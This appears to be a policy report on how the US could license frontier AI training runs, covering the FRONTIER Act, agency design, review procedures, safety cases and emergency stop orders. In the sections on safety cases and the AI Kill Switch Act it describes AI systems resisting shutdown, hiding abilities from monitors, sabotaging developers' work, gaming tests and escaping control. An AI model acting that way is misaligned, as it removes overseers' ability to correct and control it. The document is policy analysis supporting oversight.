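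The draft covered so many subjects, from teacher training to cybersecurity, that it might have gone to eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors therefore split it up, and that eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

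### The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the rules for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and keep a register of large developers. The bill does not mention the testing center, so the Under Secretary might have to build a separate technical staff.

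The bill would license private assessors rather than AI developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a license, an assessor would submit a plan of its testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The assessor could then see the developer's unredacted records and question the developer's staff. Its work would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

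The assessor would report at least every six months and would have to send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This would prevent the company from negotiating over the findings before the government sees them. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to correct any problems, and the assessor would have another seven days to say whether the plan was good enough.

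A developer could apparently reject the advice without breaking the law. The bill would fine companies up to $1 million a day for offenses such as denying an assessor access or failing to respond to a report, but not for failing to make the recommended corrections. The Secretary could suspend work on the model only if the risk was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system of private assessors, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such problems earlier.

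Fathom favors private assessors, arguing that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write one testing method into law. Under the bill, assessors could compete to develop better methods, and the Under Secretary would revoke the license of any assessor whose work proved inadequate. An assessor would keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. That rule is well designed because it gives assessors a strong reason to report problems.

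Competition among assessors might still push standards down, because they would compete for customers as well as on accuracy. Probably fewer than ten companies are large enough to need an assessor, so one that lost a single client over a harsh report might lose a third of its income. Auditors have had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. It would be safer for the Under Secretary to assign assessors to developers and pay the assessors from a fund that all the developers pay into.

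The larger difficulty for a superintelligence ban is the standard that assessors would apply, which is whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An assessor could honestly pass a superintelligent system if it seemed likely to cure many diseases with little risk of disaster. A standing ban would prohibit that system whatever its expected benefits. Private assessors could still run the tests under such a ban, but a government official would have to decide whether the results met the statute's definition of superintelligence.

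The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. The assessments would start slowly, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers could wait up to a year after the first assessor with room for a client received its license.

### Energy

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons, so they have guarded buildings, classified networks and staff with security clearances. Evaluators there can check whether a model would help someone design a warhead. An ordinary contractor could not do this properly, because the correct answers are secret. The department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024. These strengths help explain why Hawley and Blumenthal chose the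 department for their testing program.

The Department of Energy has less licensing experience than the Department of Commerce, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors. It also has a considerable stake in the growth of AI. In 2025 it offered federal land to companies that wanted to build AI data centers, and President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up scientific research. A department that wants AI companies as tenants and research partners would find it awkward to halt their training runs.

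A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would divide the work between the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would create an AI Risk Board based at NIST and have developers give their model weights to the NSA at least 21 days before release. The NSA can keep secrets and knows how to test a model's hacking skills. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to keep a dangerous model rather than see it destroyed.

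### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has already given one agency the job of both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from the dangers of those reactors. The Commission set up a separate regulatory staff, but the same commissioners supervised both regulation and promotion.

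By the early 1970s, few outsiders trusted the arrangement. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's reading of environmental law made "a mockery" of the statute. In 1972, the Commission began long hearings on emergency cooling systems, where experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. Congress abolished the Commission in October 1974 and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

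The split did not completely change how the regulators thought, perhaps because the staff who had licensed reactors for the old commission moved to the new one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulators. Other critics, by contrast, complain that an agency with no duty to promote nuclear power had little reason to approve new reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that.

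This history supports giving the licensing agency no duty to promote AI. If Commerce or Energy ran the system, officials who refused a license would answer to a secretary who was also responsible for the industry's success. The risk of too much caution matters less for superintelligence, which the agency is supposed to prevent, than for useful systems below the ban's threshold. Deadlines for licensing decisions on those systems could address this risk without requiring the agency to promote AI.

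### Proposals for a new body

Gladstone AI's 2024 action plan proposed a new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licenses. The plan would first use existing executive powers to put interim safeguards in place while Congress worked on the law. The dedicated office in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act comes closest to a ready-made licensing agency because it would combine permits, chip tracking and emergency powers.

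H.R. 9323, from Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, would create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence under a single secretary. The summary in PolicyRisk's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions safety standards and a system for federal agencies to report cybersecurity incidents, but no power to license developers. The department would also pay for research and infrastructure for the government's own use of AI, teach AI literacy and plan for displaced workers. If Congress later added licensing, the department would both promote and regulate AI, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear reactors.

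Sanders and Casar's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence is the only one of these bodies whose stated job includes enforcing a ban on superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific advice. That advice would be more useful if the department had to publish it and explain any decision that went against it. Otherwise, a secretary who wanted to approve a system could ignore the board without the public knowing.

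Any of these bodies would need a secure place to store and test model weights. A new regulator could contract with the national laboratories for this, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for some of its technical research. That arrangement would give the Secretary of Energy no say over the license.

### One secretary or a commission?

The FRONTIER Act, the Rivas bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would each put one person in charge. Congress has often chosen commissions instead for regulators it wanted to protect from the White House. Commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could fire them only for a cause such as neglect of duty.

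The Supreme Court took away most of that protection on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held six to three that the president could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit such firings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, on the Court's view, an agency uses executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases itself or sues on behalf of the United States. Officials who use that power must answer to the president. An AI licensing agency would do all three, so a clause protecting its members from removal would very probably fail.

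On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition." A regulator founded in 2027 would be very unlikely to qualify on that basis. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials appointed by the head of a department, a group that would include the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. But the bill doesn't give the Under Secretary this protection. Even if it did, the president could still fire the Secretary, who makes the final decisions.

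The majority opinion still allows independent advice. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the opinion as saying that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions." The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could therefore check the licensing agency's tests and publish its findings. It could not grant or revoke licenses, because those are executive powers.

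A commission would still have some advantages over a secretary. When a secretary's post is vacant, the president can usually install an acting secretary for months without a Senate vote, but the law that allows this does not cover members of independent commissions. Commissioners could also publish dissents to tell Congress and the courts when the majority had ignored evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote.

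Requiring a supermajority to approve training runs would make it harder for a president to speed up approvals by firing commissioners. Suppose the statute created five seats, allowed no party more than three, and required four votes to approve a run. If the president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three, who could approve runs on their own under an ordinary majority rule, would have to wait for the Senate to confirm a fourth.

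The supermajority rule would also let a president who wanted to stop all AI development freeze new licenses by firing two commissioners. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a simple majority renew licenses for systems that had already passed their tests. The supermajority should not apply to refusals or suspensions either, because the agency must be able to act when it finds a danger.

Commissions are slow in a crisis. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five members but gave their emergency powers to the chairman in 1980. An AI commission could work the same way: all members would vote on licenses, and the chair would handle emergencies.

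None of this makes the agency independent of the White House. In June 2025, a year before the *Slaughter* decision, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. The best protection against a president determined to weaken the licensing system is a ban with clear limits that officials cannot waive.

### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. It can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, meet their representatives constantly and may hope to work for them later. The danger is greater than usual in AI because few people understand the largest training runs, and most of them work for AI companies or used to. One disadvantage of creating a new agency just for AI is that it may hear from few people outside the industry.

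Senator Hawley objects to giving companies any role in writing the rules. MeriTalk reports that at a hearing on September 30, 2026, he answered AI executives' proposals for regulation with "No to them writing the regulations." He also opposed an antitrust exemption that would let the companies work together.

The companies should not write the rules. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to letting them, since each large developer would write its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check whether it had followed it. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, and the largest developers' assessors would also judge whether the framework was adequate. But a small office might well copy its minimum requirements from what the companies already did.

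Despite this objection, officials should consult the industry. An agency that doesn't know how developers schedule training runs might order tests at points where a developer can't safely stop. Companies can supply this information in public comments, which their critics can read and answer. Private meetings are harder to check, so the agency should publish a record of them.

Congress could also reduce officials' dependence on the industry by barring senior staff from working for a licensed developer for two years after they leave, and by letting the agency pay more than the normal civil service scale, as several financial regulators do. Without higher pay, the bar on later employment might discourage the people the agency needs. The FRONTIER Act also usefully lets participating state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers for many violations, so a company with influence at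 Commerce could still face enforcement by the states.

### Starting in one agency and moving to another

A new commission seems the best agency to run the licensing system permanently, but it could not examine applications well on its first day. Congress could start the system at the Commerce Department, using the export bureau's licensing staff and investigators, and have the national laboratories carry out the classified tests. The same statute would create the commission and set a date for it to take over.

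A quick transfer has good precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because its licensing staff already existed. The Treasury Department spent a year setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the new agency took over powers from other regulators in July 2011. An interim agency would also shorten the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

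Commerce's temporary role might easily become permanent. Commerce would not want to lose the staff and budget, and developers who had found its officials accommodating would lobby to stay under it. The Senate could also delay the move by refusing to confirm the new agency's commissioners. If Commerce kept all its powers until the new agency was ready, anyone who preferred Commerce would have a reason to keep the agency from ever being ready.

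If Commerce's powers ended on a fixed date and the commission was late, nobody could issue a license. A better rule would let Commerce renew existing licenses after the deadline, say two years from enactment, but not grant new ones. Developers could keep operating their existing systems but couldn't train larger ones until the commission was in place. Until the commission took over, Commerce should also keep its power to suspend licenses, so that the delay never left a dangerous system without a regulator.

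## How should license applications be decided?

An agency that licenses training runs has to judge systems that do not exist yet, so it will often be unsure whether to approve an application. The statute should therefore state what the developer must prove and how convincingly, how long the agency has to decide, and what happens if the agency never answers.

### The review in S. 5616

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) sets out a fairly detailed review procedure. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in December 2024 with four cosponsors from both sides of the Senate. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

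The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear and radioactive materials, or cyber operations. The models also had to be "accessible to users in the United States." Read literally, that condition excludes most models awaiting review, because normally only the developer's staff can use a model before release. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the review office with nothing to review, but a new bill should drop the condition.

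An application would have gone through these steps:

1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation that the office has designed, then sends in the results with written notice that it wants to deploy.
2. The Under Secretary who runs the office may open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it.
3. The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer must hear within five days of the end of the review and receive an explanation.
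4. The developer can request a second review and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each may take another 90 days, so a dispute could last about nine months.

The bill does not require the developer to wait for the result. It bars deployment only of models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, so a company could send its notice and publish the weights the next day. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation, and might use that power to create a waiting period.

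The bill also sets no consequence if the office misses the 90-day deadline. Courts usually let an agency act late when the statute sets none, so a refusal on day 100 would probably stand. Missing the five-day notice deadline is riskier for the office, because its power to prohibit a model depends on sending that notice on time.

The grounds for refusal are too narrow for a superintelligence ban. The office could require evaluations only for the five listed risks, so a superintelligent model with good safeguards against helping weapon makers and hackers would pass.

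### Who has to prove what

To stop a company from releasing a model under S. 5616, the Under Secretary has to determine that the model's risks are insufficiently mitigated. If the evidence is unclear, the company can release the model.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A drug maker has to show that its product is safe and, since 1962, that it is effective. If the evidence falls short, the FDA must refuse the application and doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. An AI statute could likewise require the agency to refuse a license unless the applicant has shown that the system will stay below the banned level.

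Both parts of the FDA's test, safety and effectiveness, need some adapting. Customers can judge for themselves whether a model is useful, so the developer should instead have to show that its safeguards work. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects if the benefits outweigh them, which is a reasonable safety standard for AI systems only if they fall short of superintelligence.

Congress must also decide how convincing the proof has to be. In most civil cases, a party wins by showing that its claim is more likely true than not. Under that standard, the agency would have to license a run with a 40 percent chance of producing superintelligence. The statute could require that probability to be very low, such as one in a million, but nobody can calculate it for a training run, so applicants would invent a figure. It seems better to require the agency to have high confidence that a run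 won't produce superintelligence and to explain in writing why it has that confidence. The agency should also expect stronger evidence the closer a system comes to superintelligence.

### What silence should mean

Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was too weak, and prevented automatic approval by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. Doctors abroad later linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress abolished automatic approval later that year.

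Deemed approval would do even more damage to a superintelligence ban. It would let a developer start training a superintelligent system before anybody had examined the plan, even though the system itself would still be unlawful. An administration that disliked the law could license every run by leaving the reviewers' jobs vacant, and no official would have to sign a decision. A government shutdown could also cause runs to be approved by accident. The one in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, most of a 60-day review.

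If silence means refusal, however, officials can halt an industry without a vote in Congress by leaving applications unanswered. Something similar happened with gun rights. Federal law lets people who have lost the right to own a firearm apply to have it restored, but in 1992 Congress began barring the responsible agency from spending money on individuals' applications, so the agency stopped processing them. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this inaction was not a denial, so the courts could not restore the right themselves. The right to apply stayed in the statute for decades while individuals had almost no way to use it. A president who wanted to stop AI development could likewise have a licensing agency stop processing applications, which would pause development without setting any condition for resuming it.

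A reasonable compromise is to treat new runs and existing licenses differently. Nobody should start a new run without written permission. If the agency misses its deadline, its head should have 30 days to personally approve or refuse the application and publish the reasons. After that, the developer could ask a court to order the agency to decide, but not to order it to grant the license. If a developer applies to renew a license on the same terms and the agency doesn't respond by the deadline, the developer should be allowed to continue for a limited time. A president determined to stop all AI development could still do so under these rules, but the halt would be visible and developers would have a way to challenge it.

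### Before training and before release

A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan with the FDA unless the agency objects. This is tolerable because the first trials usually expose only a few dozen volunteers to the drug. An AI agency should not copy this rule, because the training run itself could create the system that the law forbids.

S. 5616 would not have required approval before training, although developers would have had to follow federal standards for security and for reducing the five listed risks. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act is much better because it requires a permit for a high-concern training run. Presumably, a developer could not start the run if the regulator did not respond to the application.

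The Sanders–Casar bill also has a stage before training. According to Roll Call, companies would submit "pre-development plans" to the new department and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide reports that they would also need authorization to develop or distribute qualifying models. If that authorization is only the company's charter, the bill should clearly let the department reject a particular plan. Otherwise, a company with a charter could file a reckless plan and begin training. Requiring approval only for "public" deployment would also let companies use models internally without approval, which is the same gap as in S. 2938.

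A statute could combine the best parts of these procedures:

| | Before training | Before release or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submits | The planned number of operations, chips and location; results from smaller models; a forecast of abilities; plans for security and test stops | Results from every test stop; known failures; safeguards; a plan for withdrawing the system |
| The developer must show | That the run will stay well below the banned level | That the finished system is below it and the safeguards work |
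| The agency decides within | 90 days, or 30 if the run closely resembles one it has already licensed | 60 days |
| If the agency is late | No training; the head of the agency must decide within 30 days | No release or use; the same rule applies |

These deadlines are short by the standards of other regulators. The FDA aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within about 12 months of the application, or eight months for a priority drug, and it usually succeeds. Nuclear regulators took a little over two years to approve construction of Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee, and nearly four years to license two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. An AI agency that took four years would be judging plans for outdated hardware and methods.

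### Can a developer make a safety case?

Many safety regulators ask applicants for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see what evidence the conclusion depends on, which is hard to do with test scores alone.

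In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four ways an AI developer could argue that its system is safe. The developer could claim that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it is able to but outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try even without controls, or that other AI systems that have earned trust judge it to be safe.

Only the first argument helps much with a ban based on capability, because a developer has to show what a system cannot do in order to show that it is below the capability threshold. A superintelligent system would be unlawful even if it were perfectly secured or aligned with human interests. The other arguments can support a license for a dangerous system that is below the threshold.

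A developer can probably make that case for a model only slightly larger than one evaluators have studied for a year. It can point to the earlier model's failures, show how performance has changed with size, and promise to stop if a test result exceeds the forecast. Companies have already written documents of roughly this kind. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued in part that the model was not good enough at complicated sabotage to avoid being caught.

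That argument gets weaker as models improve, and it would probably fail near the threshold for the ban. The developer would have to rule out a large jump in ability during the run and show that low scores did not result from the model recognizing the tests. Nobody currently knows how to do either with high confidence. An honest agency would therefore refuse such applications, and in practice licensing would stop developers some distance below the threshold. Unlike a halt through silence, this would follow from a standard that Congress had chosen, and a developer with better evidence could apply again.

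A safety case can also become routine paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. The AI agency should assign a separate team to look for flaws in each safety case, and put that team's report in the record.

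### A hearing for the largest runs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to hold a hearing before it licensed the Vogtle reactors, even on the issues that nobody disputed. For two days in September 2011, the commissioners questioned the company and their own staff about whether the review had been good enough. The hearing was not the main cause of delay, because the technical review took most of the four years needed to decide the application. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, then voted against the license because it did not require the company to make safety changes recommended after the Fukushima accident, and he published his reasons.

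An AI agency should likewise hold a hearing on any training run larger than those it has already approved, even if no one objects, because outsiders will rarely know enough about an unreleased model to do so. Part of the hearing would have to be closed to protect trade secrets and details of dangerous abilities, but the agency could publish a summary and any dissent. Smaller runs and routine renewals would not need a hearing.

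### After the license

S. 5616 lets the Under Secretary prohibit a model or take no action, but does not expressly let the Under Secretary approve it with conditions. The bill also has no procedure for revoking permission. A review can begin only after a developer gives notice that it wants to deploy, so if researchers found six months after release that a model could design pathogens, the office would have no clear power to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders–Casar department could order companies to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative.

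A training license should cover one run, on named chips, up to a stated number of operations. Its conditions would include the test stops and protection of the weights. It should also require the developer to admit inspectors without notice, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. Consent written into the license would avoid much of the dispute over warrants, though inspectors would still need one to enter an unlicensed site.

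Developers change their models constantly, and an agency that had to approve each change would have little time for other work. Developers could make minor repairs without approval if they kept a log. A change meant to extend what the model can do, such as giving it new tools or letting more copies work together, should require new tests before use. Training beyond the licensed number of operations should require a new application.

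Licenses to operate a model might last a year, since tests improve and old results become less reassuring. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, a license for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. This rule let one reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, run for five years past its license's original end date. An AI statute should cap the extension at perhaps six months.

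The same law normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it revokes a license, except in cases of willful violations or threats to public safety. A second chance is fair to a company that filed a report late, but better paperwork cannot bring a system that has crossed the banned line into compliance. In that case, the statute should require the agency to suspend the license at once, hold a prompt hearing, and revoke the license if the finding stands. It should also specify what happens to the weights, because a developer that has lost its license still has them. Revocation here removes a danger, and Congress can treat it separately as a punishment.

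### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Critics of licensing argue that large companies can afford the lawyers and the delay, while new competitors can't. Suppose a startup rents 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each for the 69-day run in the earlier example, which costs about $50 million. If the chips sit idle during a 90-day review, the startup pays another $65 million. A large company would use its chips to serve existing customers in the meantime. Its safety case could also include results from its earlier models, while a newcomer would have no such results.

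S. 5616 states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants," but it offers them no practical help. The agency could publish example safety cases, run the official tests at its own expense, and let developers apply before they rent any chips. It could also waive fees for a first application, as the FDA does for some small companies.

These measures would reduce the advantage of large companies without removing it. Some of the remaining advantage is unavoidable if developers must prove their claims, because a company with no track record has less evidence to offer. Congress should be stricter about advantages that have nothing to do with safety, such as exemptions for models already on sale. An established company should have to meet the current standard every time it renews its license, or it could keep selling a model that a newcomer would not get a license to build.

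## Who may halt a training run or seize hardware in an emergency?

Revoking a license usually requires notice and a hearing, but a large cluster can finish a training run in a few days. A licensing agency therefore needs the power to issue an emergency stop order, which halts training or operation immediately, before a full hearing. The statute must specify which official can issue the order, what evidence is needed, what the order can require, how long it lasts, who must confirm it and how it ends.

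Four proposals would give an official some version of this power:

| Proposal | Who issues the order | What it can require | How long it lasts | Who must confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model act | The head of the new AI agency | A halt across the frontier AI industry, by Neil Chilson's account | Two months without the president's approval | The president |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down | No end date | Nobody |
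| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | The Secretary, after a hearing if the developer asks for one |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The Department of Artificial Intelligence | Disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative | No limit in the sponsors' summary | Nobody named in the summary |

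### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Secretary would act through the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026.

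The bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a new laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that "a covered incident has occurred." A system causes a covered incident if it resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage also counts. Some of these incidents might do no harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a disaster, but a forecast that a model is about to escape would not be enough to justify an order.

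The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." This makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and companies might test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. In a licensing system, though, officials would get most of their evidence from tests. If evaluators caught a half-trained model hiding its abilities at a test stop, they could not use that result to support an order. A better rule would spare companies any penalty for what a model does in a test but still let officials act on it.

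An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident," which is a useful limit. The bill lists actions such as stopping a model or suspending particular accounts, all of which concern a model that is already running. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might claim the power to halt training too, but a bill meant to prevent superintelligence should grant that power explicitly.

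The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to court, but the order has no expiry date.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a more careful procedure, with two kinds of order. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a developer's work on a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

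The developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on the last day, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can resume work, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

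If an official is slow to act, the company therefore stays shut down under the Kill Switch Act but can start again under the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's rule is fairer when the model is ordinary. But if a system may already be superintelligent, an order should stay in force until the agency has decided whether the system is lawful.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. Superintelligence is not itself a ground for an order, so the Secretary would have to explain how the system could soon cause harm on that scale. A superintelligence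 ban needs a separate ground that applies when officials have good reason to believe that a system has reached the banned level or soon will.

The bill's rule on derivative models deserves copying. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into a new one.

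### The other two proposals

As Green-Lowe described the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act, the agency could act without waiting for the White House, but a halt would end after two months unless the president extended it.

The Sanders–Casar bill offers the most useful range of actions. According to Tom's Guide, the department could disconnect a system from the internet, which is much less drastic than shutting it down. At the other extreme, the department would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence," according to Sanders and Casar's summary. Destruction can't be reversed if the department is wrong, so the statute should treat it separately from a temporary stop.

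The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and its operating records. Investigators would need both, and so would a company that wanted to prove the order was a mistake. But any stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen. The agency could hold one encrypted copy offline, have the company delete the others, and destroy the last one only after a final decision.

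### Emergency powers in nuclear and mining law

Federal regulators already stop dangerous work before a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. On March 31, 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years. There had been no accident, and under a rule like the Kill Switch Act's, the Commission would have had to wait for an incident.

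A nuclear license holder can immediately challenge such an order by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires the Secretary to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is a sensible test for a temporary halt because it requires officials to have more than a rumor but doesn't require them to prove their case within a few days.

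The Atomic Energy Act goes further and lets the Commission take back nuclear material. Under section 186, the Commission can do this as soon as it revokes a license. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety, it can take the material, or enter and operate the plant, before going through the usual procedures. Section 108 lets it suspend licenses and take back material if Congress has declared a war or national emergency. The government must pay just compensation for its use of a plant and for damage caused by taking back material under section 108.

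The Supreme Court upheld a similar power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A 1977 law required federal inspectors to halt a surface mine at once if they found an immediate danger to the public or a risk of significant, imminent environmental harm. Coal companies argued that this took their property without due process. The Court disagreed because the law gave inspectors reasonably specific criteria and gave companies a prompt hearing afterwards. A company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order to stop mining expired after 30 days if the government had not held a hearing at or near the mine.

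The Court also accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, as officials in any regulatory program are. An AI agency would probably be wrong more often. A mine inspector can see a dam that is about to fail, whereas an AI evaluator has to infer danger from test results. The statute could reduce this difference by listing facts that officials can check quickly:

- the run has gone past the licensed number of operations;
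- the model has reached a score that requires training to stop;
- the system has connected to an outside computer without permission;
- somebody has switched off the required monitoring; or
- the developer has refused to admit inspectors.

Any of these would justify a short stop while the agency found out more. None would prove that the system was superintelligent.

### Four ways to stop a developer

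**Pausing a run** is the mildest way to stop training. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so they can resume from the last copy and lose little except time. But at $3 an hour per chip, 10,000 idle chips cost $720,000 a day. A pause also does not stop earlier copies of the model that are already running elsewhere.

**Cutting network access** stops a system from reaching outside computers but lets the developer continue some work inside the data center. Officials should normally try this first when agents misbehave online. It comes too late if the system has already copied itself to another company's machines.

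**Sealing a data center** stops everything inside it, which can harm bystanders. A cloud company may run a hospital's records in the same building as a training run. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether customers could switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The agency should be able to seal just the rooms or machines involved in the emergency, rather than the whole building. It should also let engineers save logs before the power goes off, if this is safe.

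Seizing the chips is a poor response to an emergency. Ten thousand chips, installed eight to a server, fill 1,250 heavy machines, and removing them could take days. The model's weights would probably remain on separate storage drives. Seizure makes more sense later, against an owner who has ignored an order or is likely to resume training. Forfeiture law determines whether the government may keep the chips permanently.

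The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills rely on the company to carry out the order, and neither expressly lets officials seal a building or remove hardware. The Attorney General could sue a company that refused, but a large run might finish before a judge ruled. A licensing statute should let federal officers cut the network connection or the power themselves if a company does not comply within a stated number of hours.

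### Warrants and hearings

Officials do not need a warrant to order a company to pause, but they usually need one to seal a private data center or take equipment from it. They also usually need one to enter if the owner has not consented through a license.

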